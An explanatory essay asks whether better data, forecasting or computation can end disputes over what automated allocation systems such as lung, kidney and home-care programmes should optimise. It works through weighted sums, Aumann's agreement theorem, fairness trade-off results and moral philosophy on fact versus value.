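# Can information or computation resolve disagreement over what an automated allocation system should optimise?

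## What an allocation system's objective contains and where people disagree about it

An allocation system is a rule, run by software, that decides who receives a scarce good or bears a burden. Transplant networks use one to rank patients when a donor organ becomes available. School districts can use one to set starting times, and a health service might use one to fill places on a home-care programme. Whoever builds such a system has to give it an objective, which is the quantity the software maximises or minimises.

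People who accept the need for a system often disagree about its objective. For example, in *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, reports that a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a tool that could choose Boston's school start times and bus routes together, using criteria drawn from community feedback, but that the new times never took effect. Whether more information or computing power could end such a disagreement depends on which part of the objective it concerns.

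### The parts of an objective

Any allocation starts from the feasible options, the allocations that the available organs, buses or staff allow. Someone then has to predict the outcomes of each option. Criteria are the predicted outcomes that the objective includes, such as years of life gained, and a weight is a number that sets how much one criterion counts relative to another. Hard constraints exclude an option regardless of its score.

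The commonest way to put these together is a weighted sum. For an option *x* and *n* criteria, the score is

$$S(x) = w_1 r_1(x) + w_2 r_2(x) + \dots + w_n r_n(x)$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the rating of the option on criterion *i* (its predicted value, converted to a scale that all the criteria share) and $w_i$ is the weight on that criterion. The software computes *S* for every option that meets the constraints and picks the highest.

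The United States allocates donated lungs by giving each candidate a score out of 100 and making the first offer to the highest scorer. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the system, lists the weights in its *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, updated in May 2026. Expected survival over the next year without a transplant and expected survival over five years with one each carry a weight of 23.6. Being under 18 at registration carries 18.9, and closeness to the donor hospital, which HRSA calls placement efficiency, carries 15. Blood type, antibodies that rule out many donors, height, and having once been a living donor carry 4.7 each.

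The conversion from prediction to rating looks like a technicality, but it moves a lot of points. For a candidate whom the model expects to live *d* days of the coming year without new lungs, the urgency rating is

$$r = \frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}$$

Someone expected to live half the year gets a rating of about 17%, rather than the 50% a straight line would give. HRSA says it uses the curve to magnify differences among the patients closest to death. The rating for survival after transplant follows a straight line, so half of the possible five years earns half of the points. According to HRSA, the shapes of these scales come from "data analysis or value judgements".

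Blood type is a constraint rather than a weight, because a type O candidate can take lungs only from a type O donor, whatever the candidate's score. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) argues that constraints usually affect the outcome more than any optimisation within them. One of its examples is that control of the airwaves matters more to wireless communication than anything a company optimises afterwards. The paper offers no measurements, so "usually" is a guess, but the case below includes a constraint that does matter that much.

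### Three plans for 100 home-care places

Suppose a city has 100 places on a home-care programme and its staff have worked out three ways to fill them. The programme's board cares about the total healthy years gained, the healthy years gained by the worst-off group of applicants, and the share of places given out in waiting order.

| Plan | Total healthy years gained | Healthy years gained by the worst-off group | Share of places given in waiting order |
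|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 50% |
| B | 50 | 20 | 30% |
| C | 45 | 10 | 90% |

Plan A gains the most years in total, B does the most for the worst-off, and C follows the queue most closely. All three therefore lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve on one criterion without loss on another. A plan D that scored 44 years, 9 years and 80% on the three criteria would not be on the frontier, because C is better on all three. The board could discard D without arguing about values.

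Each plan's score is the weighted sum of its values, after each value is divided by the best value in its column. The divided values are (1, 0.25, 0.556) for A, (0.833, 1, 0.333) for B and (0.75, 0.5, 1) for C.

| Weights (total, worst-off, waiting order) | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.602 | 0.722 | 0.750 | C |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.514 | 0.792 | 0.688 | B |
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.821 | 0.783 | 0.750 | A |

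Each plan wins in one row, even though the predictions are identical in every row. Some changes to the weights don't change the winner. If the board raises the weight on total years and splits the remainder equally between the other two criteria, C wins until that weight reaches 0.5, B wins from there to about 0.61, and A wins above that. If two members disagree over whether the weight should be 0.35 or 0.45, the choice doesn't affect the applicants, because C wins either way.

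The result of equal weighting also depends on the rating scale, so equal weights aren't neutral. Suppose the board rescales each column so that the worst plan gets 0 and the best gets 1, which is an equally common method. With equal weights, the three plans now tie at 0.444. And if a city ordinance required at least 40% of places to be assigned in waiting order, B would be ruled out before scoring, whatever weight the board put on the worst-off.

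Kloumann and Tygert use economic terms to make the general point that choosing among the points on the Pareto frontier means answering the question of equity or fairness. Reaching the frontier is a problem of prediction and search.

### Factual, normative and mixed terms

A factual disagreement is about what is true or what a choice would bring about. A normative disagreement is about what the system should aim at, and it can remain even when the parties agree on every prediction. In the weighted sum, the predicted values are factual, while the weights and the choice of criteria are normative. Which options are feasible is mostly a factual question. Some constraints, such as blood type, are biological facts, but the 40% ordinance would be a value that lawmakers had decided must not be traded off against others.

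Several terms mix factual and normative questions. For example, the lung score uses the difference between donor and candidate heights as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for whether the lungs will fit the chest. Using this proxy raises the factual question of how well height predicts fit and the normative question of how much risk of a poor fit to accept in order to give more patients a chance. On the factual question, HRSA cites analyses showing that donors and recipients tend to be within 20 cm of each other in height.

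Thresholds also combine a factual question with a value judgement. If the home-care programme admits only people with at least a 20% chance of going into hospital within a year, a statistical model can estimate each person's chance. It can't determine the 20% cut-off, which depends on how many wasted places the board would accept to avoid one missed case. While designing the lung score, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes American organ policy, asked the public whether a score of 28 was the right cut-off in its rules for patients who need more than one organ (OPTN, 2021). It also asked whether survival on the waiting list should count twice as much as survival after transplant, which is purely a question of weight.

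Another element is the discount rate, the rate at which a later gain counts for less than an earlier one. At 3% a year, a healthy year a decade from now counts as 0.74 of a year. Part of the reason to discount may be factual, since a patient might die or the programme might close before the gain arrives. The rest is a judgement about whether a year matters less merely because it comes later. The lung score discounts more crudely, counting expected days of life after transplant in full up to 1,826 days and not at all after that. The previous score stopped at one year, so it gave no extra credit for a patient who would live for ten years over one who would die in the second.

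### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The reason for sorting terms like this goes back to the philosopher David Hume. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarked that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, he meant that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from purely factual premises, a principle the philosopher R. M. Hare called Hume's Law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, few passages in Hume have caused more controversy, and other interpreters think he meant only that people cannot first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. On that reading, someone who already has moral concepts may infer moral conclusions from facts.

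An allocation system's objective is a premise about what should be done, written as arithmetic. For example, "plan A gains the most healthy years" implies "the city should adopt plan A" only when combined with the premise that the city should adopt whichever plan gains the most healthy years.

Value judgements are harder to separate from judgements of fact in ordinary language than in logic. In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, the economist Philippe Mongin imagines asking his colleagues which of three statements express value judgements. He expects nearly all to say that "the more equal the income distribution, the more just it is" does, and most to say that a comparison of income and wealth by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, does not. He expects them to divide over "people with less than 5$ a day are in a state of poverty". Mongin concludes that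 value judgements in economics cannot always be separated from judgements of fact in practice, and that for a subclass of statements they cannot be separated even in logic.

The second column of the home-care table has this problem because "worst-off" might mean poorest, sickest or most alone, and the staff had to pick one before they could count anybody's healthy years. A board can reduce the difficulty by relabelling the column with something countable, such as the fifth of applicants with the lowest incomes. This is an improvement because the board then has to argue openly about whether that is the group it cares about.

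### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) drew a distinction related to Hume's, but between kinds of disagreement. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when one is for something and the other is against it, so they cannot both have what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* includes his example of a union and a company arguing over a pay rise. They may disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, or about how much the company could pay and still make a profit. They also disagree in attitude, because the union wants the rise and the company doesn't.

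Stevenson thought that ethical disputes nearly always involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, and that the disagreement in attitude is what makes them ethical. A dispute ends when the two sides come to want the same thing, even if some facts are still in doubt, but agreeing on all the facts doesn't end it if their aims still differ. Attitudes also determine which facts are worth arguing about, as Oxford University Press notes in a study summary of his essay on ethical disagreement. For example, a board member who gives waiting order no weight has no reason to care whether the 90% figure for plan C is accurate.

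Stevenson separated disagreement *in* attitude from disagreement *about* what attitudes people hold, which is a factual matter. The distinction is easy to lose sight of when officials survey people to find weights. Valapour and colleagues report that OPTN set some of the lung score's weights using several rounds of "revealed preference analyses", which infer weights from the choices people make. Such a study can establish how much the respondents care about patients who are hard to match, for example, but not whether the score ought to follow the respondents. A person in the minority can therefore accept every finding and still object to the weights.

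Stevenson's distinction doesn't depend on his view that moral judgements consist at least partly of attitudes, which bears on whether there are moral facts. Someone who thinks there is a correct weight for the worst-off can still separate a dispute about that weight from a dispute about how many healthy years plan B would give them.

### The fixed-predictions test

We can test any dispute over an objective by asking the parties what they would choose if a given set of predictions were true, and seeing whether they still disagree. They don't have to believe the predictions.

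Two members of the home-care board both use weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. One accepts the table and backs B. The other expects many of the worst-off applicants to refuse a place, so she puts their gain under B at 8 years instead of 20. On her figures C scores 0.938 and B scores 0.692, so she backs C. Their disagreement is factual, because both would choose B if they agreed that the true figure was 20. A third member accepts every number in the table but gives total years a weight of 0.7 and backs A, so settling the predictions would not change his choice.

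Real disputes are usually harder to separate into disagreements about facts and disagreements about values. In November 2025 the OPTN board raised the weight on placement efficiency in the lung score from 10% to 15% and reduced every other weight in proportion. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the board was responding to a rise in the number of organs going to patients out of list order. William Simmons, who identified himself as a lung transplant candidate or recipient, objected in a public comment that early modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients, a claim he took from a letter by patient groups. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, agreed that placement efficiency was a real problem but objected that the change "trades away equity to solve an operational problem". If the prediction were no extra deaths, Simmons's objection on this point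 would fall away, but most of Sinha's would remain, because it concerns which patients lose points to make placement more efficient. Sinha's objection is also partly factual, since he thinks other reforms would improve efficiency without taking those points.

The predictions have to cover everything that any party regards as relevant, which may be more than the table includes. Beliefs can also change attitudes. If the member who favours waiting order learns that people with well-connected relatives joined the list months before everyone else, he might well give waiting time less weight. The test would have classified his earlier dispute with his colleagues as normative, although it depended on his not knowing this fact about the queue. The test therefore has to be repeated when new facts come in.

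### Resolving and settling

Resolving a dispute means bringing the parties to agree for reasons that each accepts, while settling it means reaching a binding decision, whether or not they agree. This sense of "resolve" is narrower than the everyday one. It is also narrower than that of Stevenson, who counted rhetoric among the ways people bring attitudes into line. For example, winning over the third board member with a bribe would produce agreement without resolving the dispute.

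The OPTN board voted to set the weight on placement efficiency at 15%, but six months later patients and surgeons were still writing in to ask for the decision to be reversed. A procedure can also pick an outcome without the people affected having authorised the procedure. In *The Axiom of Consent*, a working paper on coordination, Farzulla (2026) treats picking an outcome and authorising the procedure as separate questions. He warns against inferring consent from a lack of resistance, since people may stay quiet because objecting is too burdensome or because they cannot leave.

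Disagreements about values can sometimes be resolved, not just settled. Mongin complains that quite a few economists take it for granted that only mathematical and factual judgements are open to rational discussion, a claim that the economist Amartya Sen attacked in 1970. Stevenson concluded only that some ethical disputes may be rationally irresolvable. The board member who backs plan A might weight the worst-off at 0.15 because he has never considered why their years might matter more, or he might have weighted them at 0.5 on another programme last year and be unable to explain the difference. His colleagues can raise either point with him without disputing any prediction.

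## Which disagreements better information resolves

If most disputes over an objective are really about predictions, better data and models should end most of them. The economist Milton Friedman held a similar view of economic policy. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953, reprinted 1966), he suggested that "disinterested citizens" of Western countries, especially the United States, disagree about policy mainly because they predict different effects from it. He expected progress in economics to remove such differences, at least in principle, but thought people "can ultimately only fight" over basic values.

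Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He thought supporters and opponents shared the aim of a living wage for everyone. Supporters predict that a legal minimum reduces poverty by raising low pay without putting many people out of work. Opponents predict that it increases poverty by putting people out of work or pushing them into worse jobs. Friedman argued that if both sides agreed on the prediction, they would be a long way towards consensus, although they might still differ over the law's political or social effects.

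If Friedman's claim held for the home-care board, its members would use roughly the same weights and argue about the figures in the table. That describes the two members who disagree over whether plan B gives the worst-off 20 healthy years or 8, but not the third member, who accepts the table and backs plan A. Friedman thought the same pattern held for trade unions, price controls, tariffs and even socialism. He cited no survey of what people on each side believed, and he acknowledged that his claim was an empirical one, which evidence could overturn.

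Friedman's claim covers only "disinterested" people. This excludes anyone with something to gain or lose, and those people argue most about an allocation system. A lung candidate who drops down the list when placement efficiency gets more weight may accept every forecast and still object. Friedman also thought that laymen and experts alike are tempted to fit their factual conclusions to the values they already hold. If they do, someone whose prediction fails may switch to another that supports the same policy.

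Mongin points out that Friedman's own best-known recommendation needed more than predictions. Friedman wanted central banks to increase the money supply by a fixed percentage each year. He argued that faster growth raises employment only temporarily but leaves inflation higher, so defending the rule meant weighing temporary jobs against lasting inflation. Other economists disputed the argument, but according to Mongin nobody objected that such weighing was outside an economist's job.

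### Measurements that contain a value judgement

Friedman's division assumes that people can state their predictions without evaluating anything, but Mongin gives a counter-example. A development economist claims that people with enough food, basic schooling and health care do not live in poverty. A critic replies that they do, if they can afford nothing beyond those basics. The two may agree about what these people eat and which schools they attend, but they disagree about the word "poverty" because the economist regards the condition as fairly desirable and the critic regards it as bad. Another household survey wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Mongin does treat some other measures as plain facts, such as tons of cement, numbers of supermarkets and income tax rates.

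Official statistics often contain the same mixture, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma shows in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy* (2023). Britain's headline inflation index follows the prices of 700 goods and weights each household by its share of total spending, so the prices that richer households pay count for more. Suppose a rich household spends £4,000 a month and its prices rise by 2%, while a poor household spends £1,000 and its prices rise by 10%. Inflation is 3.6% with spending weights and 6% if each household counts equally, and neither figure contains an error.

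Thoma separates several disagreements that one statistic can hide. People may disagree about what to count (for example, the cost of what households buy now or the cost of their basic needs), how to put unlike things on one scale, how much weight each person should get, and how much the whole measure matters compared with other aims. Anti-poverty campaigners told the Office for National Statistics that its index suited richer households. Separate figures for each income group would partly meet that complaint, but not the campaigners' other complaint that the standard basket has too few of the cheap own-brand products on which the poorest rely.

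Thoma proposes publishing several indicators side by side, or tools that let readers change the weights. Otherwise, she argues, only people who share the values built into the official figure have numbers to support their case. The home-care staff could do this by replacing the single column for the worst-off with three columns, for the poorest, the sickest and the most isolated applicants.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

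Suppose the staff have done this and the board's members still predict different figures. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge, even if their information differs. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability they arrive at afterwards.

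A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. This requires more than knowing each other's posteriors. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states of the world, in which one person's posterior is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can still disagree because the second person isn't sure that the first knows her posterior.

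The proof takes only a few lines. A person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and she knows only which cell contains the true state. Let *P* be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and consists of whole cells for both people. If it is common knowledge that the first person's posterior for event *A* is $q_1$, then it must be $q_1$ in every one of her cells $P_j$ inside *P*, so that

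$$p(A \cap P_j) = q_1\, p(P_j)$$

where *p* is the shared prior. Adding these equations over all her cells gives $p(A \cap P) = q_1\, p(P)$. The same steps for the second person give $p(A \cap P) = q_2\, p(P)$, and therefore $q_1 = q_2$.

Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. One person tosses it once and gets heads, so her posterior probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. The other tosses it once and gets tails, so his is 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If each had instead tossed the coin four times, with one getting three heads and the other three tails, they would have announced the same figures. Neither would know how many tosses the other had made, so they might have to announce revised figures several times before reaching the agreement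 that the theorem guarantees.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that such conversations might take absurdly long, which would explain why real people don't have them. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, then proved the opposite. For two people to come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, a number of messages of order

$$\frac{1}{\delta \varepsilon^2}$$

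is enough, even if each message has only two bits. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the expression equals 1,000, and halving $\varepsilon$ raises it to 4,000. (The actual count also depends on a constant.) The bound doesn't depend on how much the two people know, so experts with a million patient records each need no more messages than experts with ten.

The calculations between messages are harder. Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, and he concedes that it is impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) generalises his bounds from a single number to several quantities at once, which is closer to what a board with a table of predictions would need.

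The most doubtful assumption here is that people share a common prior. Aumann thought his result might be evidence against it, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities, though he noted that biases in reasoning could also explain this. Aaronson concluded that if reaching agreement doesn't require a long conversation, lasting disagreement probably comes from differences in people's priors. He argues that Sunday school lessons partly set five-year-olds' priors, rather than updating a shared prior over all possible religions.

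He also shows how strange ordinary conversation would be if people met the theorem's conditions. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. Under those conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, whereas most people would be pleased to get a colleague to 15%. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies assumptions that Aumann's statement of the theorem leaves out. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each revises it by the standard rule of probability.

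A board can imitate some of these conditions. Its members could choose a statistical model before they see any data and write down which results would change their estimates. They would then have something like a common prior for that question, even if they had none for religion or politics.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover weights

Aumann's proof works because both posteriors are averages of one prior over the same set of states. A weight is not the probability of any event. Suppose two board members have exchanged all their information and now expect the same rating $\bar r_i(x)$ for every option *x* on every criterion *i*. One uses weights $w_i$ and the other uses $v_i$. The difference between their scores for the option is

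$$S_w(x) - S_v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - v_i)\, \bar r_i(x)$$

The theorem concerns only the ratings. It does not imply that $w_i - v_i$ is zero, so two members who agree on every entry in the home-care table can still make different choices, one choosing A and the other B.

Someone who believes in moral facts might object that "the worst-off should have a weight of 0.5" is either true or false, and that people can give it a probability. The theorem would then apply if the two people had a common prior over moral statements, but people who disagree about the worst-off usually don't have one. They would also have to agree on what counts as evidence for a weight, whereas people who disagree about hospital admissions can at least wait and count them.

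### A health programme that predicted costs

American health systems run care-management programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to score patients by risk. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) reported a now well-known error in one widely used product. They reasoned that if the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill. They compared signs of uncontrolled illness in the two groups at each score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker.

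The software predicted future health-care costs and used them as a measure of illness. SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study note that the software predicted costs accurately. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on other patients who were equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

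*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. It also stresses that the original finding came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The 2019 figures don't show how current products behave.

The evidence could end this dispute because the programme's stated purpose was to help patients with the greatest health needs, and anyone who shared that purpose had a reason to change the software. But an insurer that wanted the programme to reduce spending could have accepted every number in the study and kept predicting costs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the aim differently again, as finding the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and they may not be the sickest. The correction therefore presupposed that illness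 should decide who gets a place.

More data would not have exposed the mistake by itself, and might have made it worse, because extra information helps only if the model is predicting the right thing. Suppose that patients who live far from a hospital go less often and so cost less, but are slightly sicker than average. Adding distance to a model that predicts cost would improve its cost predictions but worsen its ranking of patients by illness, because it would move these patients down the list.

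### A formula that delayed kidney patients

American kidney allocation had a different problem, in a formula that estimated patients' kidney function. Doctors measure creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and combine it with age and sex to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. A low eGFR means poor kidney function. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that the formula also adjusted for Black race, giving a Black patient a higher eGFR than a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex.

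This mattered because a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to earn waiting-time priority only when the value falls below 20, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. A common version of the formula, published in 2009, multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A Black patient whose value was 18 without the multiplier would have been recorded at 20.9 and earned no waiting time. In July 2022, OPTN banned formulas with a race variable. From 5 January 2023, it also required transplant programmes to find Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and apply to have their lost time restored.

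In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published an evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of them Black, according to HealthDay (2026). Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years. The total was 51,061 years, which works out at an average of 2.4 years, so some candidates gained far more than the median.

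The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares a rate's level and trend before and after a policy. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The rate then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, but it fell equally fast among other candidates, so the decline doesn't suggest that the policy's effect was wearing off.

A study like this can't rule out every other cause, but its results by donor type support the policy as the explanation. ConsultantLive reports that transplants from deceased donors rose among Black candidates, while those from living donors showed no significant change. Waiting time affects who gets a deceased donor's kidney, whereas a living donor usually chooses the recipient. Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works, adds that transplant centres varied in how consistently they used the modifications and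 that Black patients still don't receive transplants equitably.

The policy presupposed that waiting time should count towards priority and that the system should repair past errors. OPTN could have banned the old formula in 2022 and left existing waiting times alone, which would have corrected future estimates without compensating anybody. Restoring lost time moves some candidates ahead of others who had done nothing wrong. If the number of kidneys had stayed fixed, the rate among other candidates would have had to fall by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings to offset the gain. The researchers found no significant change in that group (the estimate was +0.6). Someone who thought past errors should stand could accept these results and still oppose the policy.

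Even the ban on the race variable replaced one error with another for Black patients. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who published a race-free replacement formula in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, compared formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. For Black participants, the older formula's median error was 3.7 units too high, and the new formula's was 3.6 units too low. With a threshold of 20, an estimate that is too high delays the start of a patient's waiting time, and one that is too low starts it early. Because the errors are about the same size, anyone who prefers the new formula must think it worse to start Black patients' waiting time late than early, or must object to using race for some other reason.

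Removing race from a clinical algorithm does not always help Black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a model of cancer risk in which family history was less reliably recorded for Black participants. The version without race underestimated their risk. With the race adjustment, 74.4% of the people in the top half of predicted risk were Black, compared with 66.1% without it. Whether a race variable makes a particular prediction more accurate is a factual question, and the answer differs between diseases.

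### When measures of fairness conflict

In both cases, the critics could point to a mistaken estimate. A dispute over COMPAS, American court software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, was harder to resolve because the two sides used the same records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the software had rated Black people as higher-risk about twice as often as White people. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in either group, and both claims were broadly correct.

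The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how this could happen in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Take a model that flags some members of a group as likely to have an outcome, such as going into hospital within a year. Her result connects four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who will have the outcome.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who will have it.
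- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who will have it but whom the model doesn't flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who won't have it but whom the model flags.

In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags $Np(1-FNR)$ and wrongly flags $N(1-p)FPR$. By the definition of PPV, there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore

$$N(1-p)\,FPR = Np\,(1-FNR)\,\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

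and dividing both sides by $N(1-p)$ gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR), their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives or flags nobody correctly. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 applicants to the home-care programme, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each.

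| | Group with base rate 0.5 | Group with base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will go into hospital | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Will not go into hospital | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The programme could equalise the false positive rates by flagging more people in the second group. Wrongly flagging 240 people there instead of 60 would raise the rate to 30%, the same as in the first group. But only 140 of the 380 people flagged would then go into hospital, so a flagged person's chance of going into hospital would be 37% in the second group and 70% in the first.

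*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves that a risk score can meet three conditions together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The first condition is that the score is calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The second is that the average score of people who will have the outcome is the same in both groups. The third is that the average score of people who won't have it is also the same in both groups.

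The reason is short enough to show. Let *x* be the average score of people who will have the outcome and *y* the average score of people who won't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $px + (1-p)y = p$, which rearranges to

$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

For each base rate this is a straight line, and lines for different base rates meet only at $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. At that point, everyone who will have the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

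Better information can therefore reduce the conflict. If the home-care model improved until the PPV was 0.9 and the FNR was 0.1, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 2.5%. The first would still be four times the second, because the ratio depends only on the base rates, but far fewer people would be affected. Better information can also show that the recorded base rates are wrong. If one group is admitted to hospital less often because it has less access to care, as with the patients in the 2019 study, its recorded base rate understates its illness, and the true rates may be closer together.

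Until prediction is perfect, someone has to decide which measure to equalise, and the choice depends on what a flag does to people. A false positive in court may mean a defendant loses his freedom. In the home-care programme, a false positive gives a place to someone who would have stayed out of hospital anyway, and the applicant with reason to complain is the one the model failed to flag.

If the predictions became perfect, the model would flag exactly the 700 applicants who would go into hospital, 500 from one group and 200 from the other. The city would still have only 100 places. It could divide them in proportion to the flags, giving 71 to the first group and 29 to the second, or give 50 to each. It could also ignore the groups and serve the people who had waited longest, or those whom home care would help most. Knowing exactly who will go into hospital doesn't determine which of these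 is right.

### What AI forecasting adds

Language models can now give a probability for almost any question about the future, including those in the home-care table. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares models' forecasts with people's, reported that the best model still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. A more serious problem for allocation disputes is that these tests can score only questions whose answers become known. Once the city adopts plan B, nobody can observe how many healthy years plan A would have produced. A good record on elections or prices gives the board some reason to trust a forecast about home care, but a small trial of each plan would give it a better reason.

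Forecasts are most useful when the board knows which figure its decision depends on. The two members who share weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 disagree about how many healthy years plan B would give the worst-off. With the other figures fixed, their weights favour B if the number is above about 14.1 and C if it is below. A forecast of 17 to 21 would resolve their dispute if both trusted it, even without an exact number. A forecast of 8 to 20 would not, because the range includes numbers on both sides of 14.1. A forecast that resolved this dispute could also start a new one, for instance by showing a group of applicants that they would lose from a plan they had supported.

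## Whether fully informed people would come to share values

The third member of the home-care board accepts every figure in the table and still backs plan A, so no forecast will change his mind. But he might give the worst-off more weight if he knew what their lives were like, or if he spent a year thinking about why he favours the total. If everyone who learned and reflected in this way ended up with the same weights, people would disagree over values only because they lacked information or hadn't thought enough, and in principle somebody could work out which weights they would agree on.

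### Moral facts and moral agreement

There could be a correct weight for an allocation system to give the worst-off even if inquiry would never bring people to agree on it. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, but no inquiry will establish how many. People could also come to agree on a weight without any weight being correct. Nearly everybody would rather not be burned, and their similar nervous systems explain this well enough whether or not there are moral facts about pain.

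Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, two board members who disagree about a weight disagree about a fact, and at least one of them is wrong. But their dispute would still be normative. More data on outcomes need not settle who is wrong, because the table of healthy years would be the same whether the correct weight were 0.15 or 0.5.

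Expressivists, including Stevenson early on and more recently Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, hold that a moral statement expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. On their view, the two members have conflicting attitudes and neither has made a factual mistake. Argument can still end the disagreement if it shows one of them that his own attitudes conflict, as it might if he gave the worst-off more weight on another programme.

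So neither theory settles whether the board's members would eventually agree. A weight that everyone would accept on reflection would help them choose a plan even if no moral fact lay behind it, but they couldn't use a correct weight that nobody could recognise.

### What people would want if they knew everything

Several philosophers have defined what is good or right by what people would want under better conditions. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how each outcome would feel to everyone it affects, has no stake in the matter and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. Richard Brandt objected that two observers who met these conditions might still react differently.

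On Brandt's own account, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Someone who wants a prestigious career only because his parents praised it might lose the desire this way. Brandt allowed that rational people could end up with different desires, since some would be more benevolent than others.

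Peter Railton (1986) argued that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual, less informed one to want. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton's account of moral rightness is based on what people would approve if they had full information and counted everyone's interests equally. A board member who thinks the sickest applicants should count for more than the rest would say that requiring people to count everyone's interests equally already decides the question against her.

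Michael Smith's account requires everyone's informed desires to be the same. None of these three accounts does, although Firth's runs into difficulty if his observers disagree. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that people have a reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He adds that when two people argue about whether there is a reason to help a stranger, each takes the other to be mistaken, so they can't each be talking only about their own desires. They are therefore assuming that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. Smith accepts that if fully rational people would want different things, there are no reasons of this kind at all.

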